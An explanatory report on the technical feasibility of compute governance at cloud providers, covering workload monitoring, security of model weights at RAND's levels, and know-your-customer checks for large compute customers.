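# Technical feasibility of compute governance measures at cloud providers

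## What cloud providers can see and control

Compute governance uses computing hardware to carry out AI policy. Training an advanced AI model takes thousands or tens of thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks. Many developers rent those chips from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Oracle, and smaller firms like CoreWeave and Lambda Labs. A government that wants to know who is training a powerful model, or to stop them, might therefore turn to the provider as well as the developer.

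*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) explains why hardware is better suited to governance than data or algorithms. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, their owners can refuse access to them, anyone with the right records can count them, and a few companies dominate several steps of the chip supply chain. Some rules already set thresholds in floating-point operations (FLOP), each typically an addition or multiplication of two numbers. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training above 10²⁶ FLOP.

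Someone has to check whether a developer has crossed such a line. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud providers do part of the checking, examined task by task whether they could, and concluded that they mostly could. How far this holds depends on which parts of a rented machine the provider can still observe after handing it over.

### From chip to cluster

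The chips are accelerators, designed for the parallel arithmetic that AI requires. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google makes its own, the TPU. A provider mounts several accelerators in one server, or node, alongside ordinary processors, memory and network cards, and links many nodes into a cluster that can work on one task. The largest cluster offered in Oracle's *Deploy a Bare Metal GPU Cluster for AI Workloads* has 4,096 nodes with eight GPUs each, or 32,768 GPUs. Training Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters took 54 days on 16,384 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, according to *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025).

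The network connecting the chips matters as much as the chips. During training, the accelerators split the model or the data between them and must exchange results at every step, so one slow connection can delay them all. Oracle quotes delays of less than 10 microseconds between nodes, and its network lets nodes access GPU memory without involving the main processor. A customer who orders thousands of accelerators on a network like this is probably planning to train a large model. The provider knows about the order before the customer runs any programs, because it has to assign the nodes and configure the network.

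In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), providers rent out raw hardware on which customers run software they choose. The customer, or tenant, may use it for any workload (computing task), such as training, fine-tuning (adjusting an already trained model), inference (running a model to produce outputs) or something unrelated to AI, like a scientific simulation. Providers bill on-demand nodes by the second or the hour and reserve others for days or months at a time.

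### Who controls the driver

Of the software layers between a tenant's program and the chip, the accelerator driver is the most important for monitoring. The operating system sends work to the chip through it, and common monitoring tools use it to read the chip's internal counters. *DCGM Metrics*, the documentation for the cluster management package Omnia, describes a pipeline that collects GPU figures directly from the driver on each node, every ten seconds by default. Engineers call this in-band monitoring because it runs on the same operating system as the workload. Out-of-band monitoring uses separate hardware and needs no cooperation from that operating system.

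*Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) lists the in-band metrics that NVIDIA's management library offers on its chips from the Hopper generation (which includes the H100) onward. These include how busy the processing cores are, the mix of instructions by numerical precision, the use of the tensor units that multiply matrices, and the traffic between the GPU and the rest of the node. An observer with all of these metrics could infer a good deal about a workload without reading its code. Whether the provider can see them depends on the form of rental.

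A virtual machine is a software version of a server with its own operating system. Beneath it, the provider runs a hypervisor, which divides up the physical hardware and keeps tenants apart. The hypervisor doesn't necessarily give the provider a full view of the GPU, because providers often pass the whole GPU through to the virtual machine, and the driver then runs inside the tenant's operating system. In Google Cloud's *Install GPU drivers*, the customer connects to the machine and installs NVIDIA's software there. In Ubuntu's *Installing NVIDIA GPU Drivers On Oracle Cloud*, whoever launches the machine chooses the driver version. Patel, Gong and colleagues found in *Towards Improved Power Management in Cloud GPUs* that GPU management tools had limited compatibility and monitoring support under cloud virtualization.

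Providers can see less when several tenants share one GPU, because virtualization hides low-level telemetry (routine hardware measurements). *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes this as an obstacle to working out how much compute each tenant used. The problem is smaller for the largest workloads, since their owners tend to rent whole machines.

A bare-metal server has no hypervisor. The tenant gets the physical machine and, according to Heim and colleagues, responsibility for all its software, while the provider keeps control of the network. The provider often supplies the initial software. According to Oracle's *NVIDIA AI Enterprise on OCI Compute*, customers can choose between Ubuntu and Oracle Linux when creating a bare-metal machine, and the Oracle Linux images come with NVIDIA drivers. DigitalOcean's *Bare Metal GPUs Release Notes* (2024) list ready-made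 configurations with set driver versions. But a tenant with full administrative rights can replace the supplied driver or delete a monitoring agent, so a provider that wants in-band data in effect needs the tenant's agreement. NVIDIA's own fleet-monitoring service also depends on agreement. According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, its agent collects a description of each machine and recurring GPU measurements, but only from machines that someone has enrolled.

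With managed services, the provider runs more of the stack. *L4* (2025) describes a training platform whose workflow resembles those of Amazon SageMaker and Google Vertex AI. The user submits a job, and the platform allocates nodes and storage, sets up the software environment the user specified, loads the data and model, and starts training. Such a provider supplies the basic GPU software and could install its own monitoring beneath the tenant's program, but it may still know little about the job. Jiang, Ren and colleagues describe a managed platform run by Huawei Cloud, where engineers knew which machines each tenant had rented but not how many training jobs were running on them or which machines belonged to which job. Tenants withheld those details for privacy reasons.

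Providers have the most control when they run the AI model themselves and sell access to its outputs. For example, *TAPAS* (2025), a scheduling system for cloud inference, places tenants' GPU virtual machines according to past temperature, power use and load, but it reconfigures instances to reduce heat or power use only when they are offered as a managed service. Heim and colleagues exclude such services from their definition of a compute provider because the customer gets a preconfigured model rather than hardware to use freely.

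Oracle sells its 4,096-node clusters as bare metal. If other providers rent out their largest clusters in the same way, providers have the weakest in-band view of the clusters a regulator would most like to observe, and must rely on what they can measure from outside.

### What the provider can still measure from outside

To bill tenants, every provider must know what type of machine each one rents, how many, and for how long. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving the cluster. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield note that inference needs constant internet traffic to serve users, whereas a training run typically reads data stored nearby, so even this coarse measure gives some indication of the workload.

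Power use is another source of information. Data-center servers generally contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that works independently of the operating system. According to NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, operators of the company's DGX servers can use this controller to collect data on power consumption and performance, and to limit the power of nodes, GPUs, processors and memory. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*, a guide to one of these models, also shows how someone with the controller's credentials can update the firmware of the GPU components. A provider that keeps those credentials to itself can therefore still take measurements and exercise some control over the machine, whatever the tenant installs on it. The documentation covers NVIDIA's own server designs, and other makers' machines may offer more or less. Power readings are also less specific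 than driver counters, because they show how hard a machine is working but only indirectly indicate what it is working on.

The physical layout can keep the out-of-band management channel separate from the tenant's traffic. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (2026) describes a research data center where out-of-band management has three network switches of its own and six others carry ordinary traffic within the cluster. The switches are closed appliances that cannot run monitoring software, so the operators measure their electricity use at the power distribution units that feed them.

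Network switches turn out to give away much more than power does. A provider can have its switches copy the relevant parts of passing packets to a storage server. The resulting record of each flow contains its start time, source, destination, size and duration, and the switches it crossed. The content of the messages is not needed. Jiang and colleagues used records of this kind to diagnose slow training jobs on the Huawei Cloud platform without touching the tenants' software. Their method rests on the fact that GPUs working on the same job talk to each other and to nobody else:

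1. The software puts any two GPUs that exchange traffic into the same group. Traffic between GPUs inside one server never reaches a switch, so it then merges groups that span exactly the same set of servers. Each merged group is one job.
2. It works out how each job divides its labor. In pipeline parallelism every GPU holds some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next, in flows of a constant size. In data parallelism every GPU, or set of GPUs, holds a copy of the model, and the copies synchronize at the end of each step in larger flows of varying sizes.
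3. It uses the pauses between bursts of synchronization to mark where one training step ends and the next begins, and so builds a timeline for every GPU.

This procedure identified 19 training jobs from one minute of traffic on a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, and the engineers then confirmed them with the tenants. The timeline reconstructed for a separate job on 1,024 GPUs differed from the job's own logs by less than 0.3%. The method had been running on the production platform since October 2024.

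This is strong evidence that a provider can learn the size and rhythm of a training job, and which servers it uses, from equipment the provider fully controls. It is weaker evidence that a provider can recognize training in the first place, because the platform is for training language models and the grouping rule would group the servers of any workload whose parts communicate.

### The four roles and the verdict of 2024

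Heim and colleagues assign cloud providers four roles in AI regulation. Security means protecting models, training data and infrastructure against theft and attack. Record keeping means collecting and retaining selected information about customers and their hardware use. Verification means actively checking who customers are, what they run and whether their declarations are true. Enforcement means limiting or withdrawing access to compute. Airlines already perform all four roles when they maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding.

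Verification requires more of a provider than record keeping does. A provider that keeps records only has to store usage data. To verify, it must also compare that data with what the developer has declared, for example that it is training several small models and not a large one that would require a report to the government. Heim and colleagues separate both roles from reporting. A provider could keep its records private and pass them on only when it finds a violation or receives a lawful request. Enforcement does not have to wait for the provider's own checks, since a government might act on intelligence from elsewhere.

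The table condenses their verdicts. Pre-training, which appears in two of the rows, is the main stage of training, before any fine-tuning.

| Role | What the provider would use | Verdict of Heim and colleagues, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Guards and locks, access controls, firmware updates, separation of tenants, firewalls | Feasible against low-end threats, in a supporting role; not against well-resourced, persistent experts |
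| Record keeping | Customer and usage records that providers already hold | Highly feasible |
| Verification: identity | Identity documents, company and payment details, connection data | Likely feasible with a rigorous process, for customers of large-scale compute |
| Verification: workload classification (what kind of task is running) | Hardware ordered, power, network traffic, chip utilization | Likely feasible for large-scale pre-training and inference |
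| Verification: compute accounting (how many operations a customer has used) | Chip-hours, hardware counters, power, network traffic | Feasible for large-scale pre-training and inference |
| Verification: detailed workload verification (facts about code, data or model) | Direct inspection, or in future confidential computing, which lets a tenant prove a fact without showing the rest | Not possible without seeing the customer's code or data |
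| Enforcement: account level | Physical and software control over the hardware | Highly feasible and already in wide use |
| Enforcement: model level | A way to recognize and stop a particular model | Not possible without seeing the customer's code or data |

These are informed judgments, as Heim and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They held six interviews with large and small commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They also read the privacy policies of Amazon Web Services, CoreWeave, FluidStack, Google Cloud, Lambda Labs and Microsoft, and drew on published research by Google, Microsoft and Alibaba about how those companies analyze data from their clusters. For workload classification, they relied on other researchers' experiments, mostly on scientific computing clusters.

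Six interviews are enough to show that some providers collect detailed technical data and use it to optimize their services, but not that all providers do or that the data are complete enough to support a legal accusation. Heim and colleagues note that no major provider publishes its exact procedures for measuring and invoicing use. They also acknowledge that the verdicts rely on customers' good behavior. The open problems they list include tenants who disguise their workloads or spread one training run over several providers.

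### Five kinds of data

The verdicts are based on an inventory of what providers hold, divided into five categories. For each category, Heim and colleagues asked whether providers already collect it and whether a customer could get around it.

Providers already collect customer information such as names, billing addresses, payment cards, IP addresses and device identifiers. This is the easiest type of information to fake because most of it comes from the customer, and Heim and colleagues accept that a customer could spoof much of it.

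Billing information consists of the hardware that a customer requested and the hours that it was in use. Providers write this record themselves, and Heim and colleagues rate falsification by the customer as highly difficult or impossible. However, the record doesn't show what the hardware was used for. A tenant who rented a thousand nodes for a month may have trained one large model or twenty small ones, served a chatbot, or left half the machines idle. Chip-hours set an upper limit on the compute that went into any single workload, but provide little information about how much it actually used.

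Providers collect cluster-level information, including power consumption and traffic between nodes, to keep their services healthy. A tenant cannot access the provider's switches or power meters, but can change the workload they measure, for instance by using less efficient algorithms or leaving chips partly idle. Heim and colleagues estimate that disguising power draw would substantially reduce efficiency, and that disguising network traffic could do so too. They suggest that when a single training run costs tens of millions of dollars, such losses might make many disguises too expensive. This was a conjecture, unsupported by measurements of the cost of evasion.

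Node-level information, which is collected in-band, includes how busy the cores are, how much data moves in and out of the chip's memory, and which numerical precisions the chip is using. Low precision is common in AI, which helps to distinguish it from most scientific computing. The tools to collect this data exist, and some providers do collect it. For bare-metal services, however, Heim and colleagues rate both utilization figures and precision counters as difficult to collect, which is consistent with the driver documentation of Google Cloud and Oracle. They add that counting a single customer's operations by precision would be an unusual degree of surveillance and would need clear terms of service. They again consider evasion by changing the workload, which would have a moderate cost in the case of the precision counters. A tenant who controls the driver may be able to evade detection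 more cheaply by altering the numbers the driver reports instead.

Workload-level information means the code, data and hyperparameters (the settings that govern a training run). Providers do not normally collect it and have designed their services to prevent casual inspection. Their contracts allow access only with the customer's permission, for maintenance or under legal compulsion. A customer could agree to share the information, but the method of sharing would determine how easily a dishonest customer could cheat. A provider that could watch a model's weights (its learned numerical values) change in memory would have good evidence of training, because training has to change them and a workload that hid the changes would run very inefficiently. In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged such observation impossible with the tools then available.

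The five categories differ in how hard they are to falsify and how much they reveal about the workload. Billing records are hard to falsify but show only what a tenant could have done. Driver counters come much closer to showing what the tenant did, but on bare metal the tenant controls them. Power and switch data are the most promising compromise because they vary with the workload and the provider owns the measuring instruments.

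### Four tests of feasibility

In the table, "feasible" covers four separate conditions: the data exist, the result is accurate, the measure works even when customers are dishonest, and its cost and intrusion are tolerable. A measure can meet some of these conditions but not others.

A measure that depends on a GPU's counters is feasible only if the provider can read them under the type of rental in question. It may therefore work on a managed platform but fail on a bare-metal cluster of the same size.

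How accurate a classification needs to be depends on its use. Jiang and colleagues sorted the connections within five jobs of 1,024 GPUs into pipeline and data parallelism, and got every one right from a minute of traffic. Without a final correction step, accuracy was 96.00% with one minute of data and 99.61% with ten. Either version would probably be accurate enough for an engineer looking for a fault, but a regulator would need to be more careful about errors. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate in classifying workloads may be too high if a false alarm leads to a report to the government.

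The experiments on the Huawei platform did not test whether the tool stays accurate when customers try to deceive it. The tenants worked for the same company as the engineers and had no reason to hide their jobs from a tool meant to speed them up. The results therefore don't show how the tool would handle a tenant who sends dummy traffic between unrelated machines. Banks face a similar problem when customers split a transfer into smaller ones to stay below a reporting limit, and Heim and colleagues expect developers to try similar tactics as the incentives grow.

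The burden and intrusiveness of monitoring must be tolerable for the provider and for its tenants, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Jiang and colleagues report that a rival profiling tool, which attaches to the training process, slowed some jobs by 5%, while copying traffic at the switch caused almost no slowdown. External power meters are accurate, but *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that they need dedicated equipment and do not scale easily to large clusters. The volume of data is also a burden, since 100,000 GPUs generate terabytes of measurements a day, according to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026), a survey of the field.

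The intrusion on customers' privacy is harder to estimate. The same survey reports that public cloud providers restrict access to hardware telemetry because attackers can infer sensitive activity from it. One attack, GateBleed, reconstructed proprietary data and the hidden internal routing of an AI model from the delays that occur when parts of a chip wake from a power-saving state. Telemetry that a provider collects for oversight could expose its customers in the same way, so the provider would have to guard it about as closely as the customers' own data. This risk supports Heim and colleagues' recommendation to limit detailed monitoring to the few customers who rent enough hardware to train or deploy a frontier model.

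## Securing the infrastructure and the models on it

Cloud providers were securing their data centers long before anyone proposed it as AI policy, since few companies would put valuable data on a machine that strangers could read. The weights of a trained AI model are an unusually valuable target. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains that a thief who has the weights needs only enough hardware for inference and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. The thief avoids the cost of training, a reported $78 million for GPT-4, and escapes any restrictions and monitoring the developer applied. Rules about who may develop or use a dangerous model therefore have little effect if outsiders can copy the weights.

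### How provider and customer divide the work

According to Heim and colleagues, the provider usually protects the premises with guards, locks and cameras. It also updates the firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware), disposes of old equipment securely, keeps tenants apart and runs the firewalls. The customer looks after its own accounts, staff, code and stored data. Many providers supply tools for this, such as encrypted storage and user access controls, but the customer has to use them properly.

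A cloud provider and its customer can't make up for each other's neglect of security. An intruder who logs in with a password stolen from one of the customer's employees looks to the provider like the customer, so guarding the building doesn't help. The customer's password rules also can't stop a technician from tampering with a server.

### From storage to accelerator memory

A developer may store a finished model with a cloud provider and later load it onto rented accelerators to serve users. The provider secures the disks that hold the weights, which may run to terabytes, while the customer decides which accounts may open the file and where copies may exist. Encryption protects the file only as well as the customer protects the key, so RAND recommends a dedicated key-management system. Even then, an engineer may leave a second copy somewhere less secure, which RAND lists among the ways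 attackers bypass a main security system.

The file crosses the provider's network to reach the node. The provider's firewalls and network separation keep other tenants away from the traffic. If the customer has also encrypted the transfer, anyone who intercepts the file cannot read it.

The customer's software then decrypts the weights in the node's main memory. In an ordinary setup, their protection from then on depends on isolation. On a virtual machine, the provider's hypervisor stops neighboring tenants from reading that memory, but it can't stop an intruder who has taken over the customer's own operating system. On bare metal, the provider mainly has to ensure that the firmware is sound and that no previous tenant has altered it.

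Finally, the software copies the weights into accelerator memory and, for a large model, splits them across many chips that exchange data over fast links. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from AI laboratories, proposes keeping the weights encrypted until they are inside the accelerator. The main processor would then never hold a readable copy that the provider or an intruder in the customer's operating system could take. The draft also proposes encrypting the links between chips.

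Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator itself to control memory isolation and code checks, but current hardware falls short of this. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, both depend on a trusted execution environment in the main processor, a protected area that the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. For these functions, the provider and the customer can use only the protection the chipmaker has built in.

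### Who inside the provider can reach a tenant's machine

Traditional virtualization pairs the hypervisor with a management domain, a privileged system that administrators use to run the server. AWS gives the example of "Dom0" in the Xen hypervisor. Anyone who controls such a domain, whether an employee or an intruder with an employee's credentials, may be able to access the tenants' machines.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has tried to remove that route. Its Nitro System, launched in 2017, moves virtualization, storage and networking functions onto dedicated hardware and leaves only a minimal hypervisor on the server. AWS states that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host, read the memory of a customer's machine or read its encrypted storage. Staff do maintenance through a limited set of administrative commands that the system authenticates and logs, none of which gives access to customer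 data. AWS's *Passive communications design* adds that Nitro components never start outbound connections in normal operation. A single hardened service listens for commands, checks their parameters and returns results. AWS says the same protection covers data sent to GPUs and to its own AI chips (AWSInsider, 2024).

Most of the evidence for these claims comes from AWS. The company's slides for a confidential-computing conference, AWS (2026), cite a 2023 review in which the security firm NCC Group affirmed the claims. Formal verification, which mathematically proves that software behaves as specified in every possible state, provides stronger evidence. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes a small component that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. AWS has proved that this component prevents unauthorized parties from reading or changing a virtual machine's private data.

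The proofs cover the commands that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and assume the compiler and hardware work correctly. The component is available on servers with Graviton5, AWS's own general-purpose processor, so the proofs don't automatically apply to GPU servers built around other processors. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, which would make the claim easier to check.

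Even with a software lock-out, technicians still enter the building to replace parts, and someone with physical access to a server can attack the hardware directly. Thiergart and colleagues note that chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the threats their commercial confidential-computing products are meant to withstand.

### Security levels for model weights

RAND defines five security levels by which attackers a system can probably stop. It compiled 38 ways to steal model weights and asked experts how feasible each would be for attackers of different abilities. It then assigned defenses to each level, and each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND offers these lists as rough benchmarks, and meeting one doesn't guarantee the corresponding protection.

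| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples of what the level adds in the data center |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Use of a cloud provider's data center |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Guards, restricted entry, visitor logs |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Frequent sweeps for intruders and unauthorized devices |
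| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing to protect weights in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone |

The March 2024 assessment that ordinary cloud security works against low-end threats but not against well-resourced experts corresponds to about SL2 on this scale. It assumes that the customer also follows best practice, and it does not establish whether such security would stop the criminals and insiders of SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, rates the security of frontier AI companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. If so, the leading developers have moved somewhat beyond the 2024 baseline. But this is a general rating of AI companies, and the cloud providers they rent from may be more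 or less secure.

The negative half of the verdict has held up better. In mid-2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible, and thought that off-the-shelf products could not defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues were still aiming to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and a budget of up to $1 billion. They doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough to meet this threat without government help.

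Experts agree much less about SL4 and SL5 than about the lower levels. Some of those RAND consulted thought that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The public record can't resolve this disagreement. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A provider with no known theft may have good security, or it may have failed to detect a theft.

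AWS's proofs make it harder for a tenant or an AWS operator to break the isolation between machines. But a state-backed group could still bribe a customer's engineer or compromise equipment before it reaches the data center, and the proofs assume the hardware is sound. RAND stresses that extra investment against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in defenses against another.

### What only the provider can supply

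Many requirements at the higher levels concern the building, so a tenant who rents machines remotely can't meet them. Thiergart and colleagues would house all of the protected network's hardware in rooms built to standards for classified information, with interlocking doors and no wireless devices. Racks holding the most sensitive systems would need shielding that weakens electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold reduction in power, because a capable attacker can extract information from a machine's emissions. These features are expensive to add later, which is why the draft concentrates on measures that take years to plan.

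The provider also largely controls staffing. Under the draft, only people with the highest level of vetting could enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Everyone else, including a vendor's repair technician, would need a continuous escort. A cloud provider that hosts many customers in one hall would have to change its routines considerably to comply.

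The provider is also well placed to limit how fast data can leave. RAND includes hardware-enforced limits on output at SL4, and Thiergart and colleagues make them the last line of defense. The approach relies on weights being much larger than the outputs a model needs to send. If the weights fill one terabyte and a device caps outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, copying them would take about 93 days, while the same connection could carry about 125,000 characters of plain text every second. A customer could set such a limit in its own software, but an intruder who took over that software could remove it. The intruder would not be able to reach a device on the provider's network.

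RAND's experts argued heatedly over the cap on data transfers. Some thought it extremely useful and little hindrance to legitimate use, while others thought it both ineffective and harmful. The draft standard would require each protected group of machines to fit in one facility, and any transfer above the cap to travel on encrypted physical media. This might make it impractical to train a model across several sites, since the sites need to exchange large amounts of data during training.

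The provider depends on its suppliers to meet some requirements. Accelerators that control access to their own memory or resist tampering take years to design, and buyers have to ask for these features before the design is final. A large provider has more influence over chipmakers than most of its tenants do.

Even a provider that met every requirement would protect only part of what a developer wants to keep secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. Securing the data center does little to protect this knowledge, because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation may be enough to pass some of it on.

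### Locking operators out while asking them to monitor

AWS designed Nitro so that its own staff can't read what tenants are doing. A regulator who asked the company to check a tenant's code or model would be asking for access that the design removes. AWS acknowledges that this restriction sometimes prevents its engineers from debugging a subtle fault in place, so they have to reproduce it with the customer on separate hardware. AWS has also written the restrictions into its service terms, so inspection would require a new contract as well as a new design.

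A provider could build a privileged monitoring tool into every server, but this would give attackers a new target. Anyone who compromised the tool would have access to all the data it could read, across all tenants. The tool would be more valuable to attackers if a regulator wanted more detailed monitoring.

The conflict is much milder for measures that don't require access to the tenant's memory. A provider without that access still has its billing records, power readings and switch data, and nothing in the Nitro design rules out the switch-record method that Jiang and colleagues used on Huawei's platform. The provider can also suspend an account without seeing the workload it runs.

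At SL5, security measures begin to interfere with these outside measurements too. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes injecting noise and adding delays so that an attacker can't infer secrets from a machine's physical behavior. Depending on where the tenant applies them, these defenses could also blur the patterns a provider would use to recognize training. Shielding and power conditioning, which stop signals from leaving the building, don't obstruct a provider with meters inside. The measurements would also have to leave an isolated network through a tightly restricted exit, and they would need protection because they could reveal something about the model.

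Good security also calls for more monitoring, by the developer rather than the provider. From SL3 upward, RAND expects the organization that holds the weights to watch every sensitive interaction with them and to look for anomalies automatically. A developer at that level would have detailed records of its own workloads and could share them with a regulator. But the regulator would then be relying on evidence the developer controls, which checks by the provider were meant to avoid.

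Some customers may not be able to look inside their own machines. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains how a customer can build a machine image that locks out its own staff as well as the cloud provider's. Any detailed check of such a machine would have to start from the hardware, through attestation, a signed statement about which software the machine is running.

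## Verifying customers and controlling who may rent compute

A provider can identify a customer without seeing anything on the rented machine, so the design that keeps AWS's staff out of tenants' memory doesn't stop it from doing so. Banks have long had to identify their clients to help prevent money laundering, a procedure called know-your-customer (KYC). Heim and colleagues thought KYC would probably work for customers of large-scale compute if providers did it rigorously. The US government has since built KYC into its export rules for data centers abroad, so how well those rules work depends a good deal on how much a provider can learn about the people behind an order.

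### Checking a large customer

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks to rent 2,000 accelerators for six months. The provider first collects the company's legal name, registration number, address and directors, the identity of the person placing the order, the payment details and a description of the planned work. A web form can gather all of this, but at this stage the provider has only the information the customer chose to give.

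The provider then compares the customer's answers with sources the customer doesn't control. It can look the company up in the Singapore register, check that the account paying the bill is in the company's name, examine the directors' identity documents, and see whether the customer logs in from the country it gave. Where registers are online, software can do most of this in minutes, and it is good at catching companies that don't exist. A shell company, which exists on paper to act for somebody else, passes these checks because its registration, directors and bank account are all genuine. Fist points out in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* that a customer who can afford a frontier training run can also afford shell companies, forged identification and disguised IP addresses.

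To identify who is behind a shell company, the provider has to trace its beneficial owners, the people or entities that ultimately own or control it. A shell company in Singapore, for example, may belong to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, which belongs to a fund whose largest investor is a firm in Shanghai. The provider needs a document that names the owner at each step. Commercial databases can supply the records that are public. Where a jurisdiction keeps ownership confidential, the provider has to ask the customer for its share registers and decide whether to believe them. If a nominee holds the shares on someone else's instructions, the registers will name the nominee instead of the person giving the instructions.

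Ownership rules usually need a cutoff, and a customer who knows the cutoff can stay below it. The US Entity List names organizations to which nobody may supply specified goods without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, extended those restrictions in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* to any company at least 50% owned by listed organizations. Holdings are added together, so the rule would cover a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 25% by another, but not if the stakes were 30% and 19%. BIS (2025) then suspended the rule for a year, until November 9, 2026, unless it extended the suspension. An ownership percentage is also a poor measure of control, because a firm with a small stake may appoint the company's directors or be its only client.

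Once the provider has the names of the company, its directors and its owners, it screens them against the Entity List and similar lists. This is the most automated part of the process. But a Chinese or Russian name can have several spellings in Latin letters, and many people may share it, so the software has to match loosely and staff have to clear the false alarms. Even if screening finds no match, the provider still has to find out where the customer's ultimate parent is based, because US chip controls apply to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China whether or not they appear on any list.

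An order for 2,000 accelerators justifies closer questions than an order for one. The provider can ask who is financing the work, why it needs so much hardware, and who will use it. It can also check whether the customer employs anyone able to train a large model. A two-month-old firm with three employees that wants a cluster worth tens of millions of dollars ought to have trouble answering. Staff have to do these checks themselves, which costs too much to do for every student who rents a GPU but little compared with the value of a very large contract.

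Finally, a customer's answers go out of date. A Chinese group may buy the Singapore company halfway through the contract, the government may add one of the company's owners to a list, or the company may ask for ten times as many accelerators. Software can check the lists again every night and raise an alert when an order grows. It can't detect a private sale of shares unless a register records the sale or the customer reports it. Contracts can require customers to report such changes, but a customer who set out to deceive the provider won't comply.

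### Resellers and the customer's own customers

The company that signs the contract often isn't the one using the chips, although everything up to this point has assumed it is. A reseller, for example, rents capacity in bulk and sublets it in smaller pieces, perhaps with its own software on top. Even a thorough investigation of the reseller will only show the provider that it is a real business with real owners. It won't identify the reseller's customers, who are the people the provider needs to know about.

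The provider can require the reseller to run the same checks, but the result then depends on a company that has less to lose and is perhaps less willing to turn customers away. Alternatively, the provider can ask for the reseller's customer list. Resellers have a commercial reason to refuse, because the provider could use the list to sell to those customers directly.

Customers who aren't resellers can cause the same problem. An AI developer may rent a cluster in its own name to train a model under contract for somebody else. The developer passes every check and uses the hardware itself, but the finished model goes to a company that couldn't have rented the cluster. The provider's identity records and billing data wouldn't reveal this, so the provider would have to ask about the developer's commercial contracts, which goes well beyond what banks usually mean by knowing a customer.

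### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that the US government set a compute threshold high enough to exclude developers far from the frontier, and adjust it as the technology changes. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones to the government. Egan and Heim saw this as more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit how much compute a customer gets and suspend access at any time, whereas a seller can't recall a chip.

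In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US IaaS providers to run a "Customer Identification Program" covering all their foreign customers, however little they rented. According to Fist, the programs were to be risk-based, so a provider could check some customers more thoroughly than others, and providers would have had to make sure that their foreign resellers ran such programs too.

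The second part of the proposal was aimed at AI. Providers would have had 15 days to report any transaction they knew of with a foreign person that could result in a large model with dangerous capabilities. The report would cover the customer, the amount of compute, the expected start and end dates, and the security of the model's weights. The proposal would also have let Commerce order providers to cut off a foreign person, or a whole country, with a pattern of malicious cyber activity. Providers would have 180 days to comply, and the order would lapse after 365 days unless Commerce extended it.

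Each design has a weakness. A compute threshold spares most customers but gives a large one a reason to split its order among several accounts, which can be linked only by tracing their ownership. A rule for all foreign customers removes that incentive but requires collecting identity documents from a great many people who rent a web server. It also gives foreign customers a reason to appear American, such as by setting up a company in Delaware. The AI reports depended on a definition that was hard to apply. Fist found no technical threshold in it beyond a model with "at least tens of billions of parameters", and a provider cannot see parameter counts in its billing records.

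Commerce had not finalized the proposal when the Biden administration ended in January 2025. The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI when he returned to office, which removed the basis for the training reports. The identity checks were based on an order against malicious cyber activity that Trump had signed in 2021. That order remained in effect, so his administration could still finalize the identity-check requirement.

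### Would it work, and at what price?

Fist supported the proposal overall but raised the objection that the customers a government most wants to find are the ones best able to hide. This objection is strongest for small and medium orders, where a shell company looks like thousands of real start-ups. It is weaker for frontier-scale orders, because so few organizations place them that a new company without a history stands out. Even when identity checks fail, they make concealment harder, since the customer needs a plausible firm with plausible staff and has to keep up the story for months. It is unknown how much this extra work deters anyone.

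Privacy is a bigger concern in cloud computing than in banking because the provider checking a customer may also be its competitor. The 2024 proposal included a request for information on training practices, including the accelerators used. Fist wondered whether a French AI laboratory would want its American cloud provider to track what it was developing, when that provider was likely to be selling its own models. He suggested trusted execution environments as a possible solution. These might protect information about the training run, but not ownership records, which the provider has to read to check.

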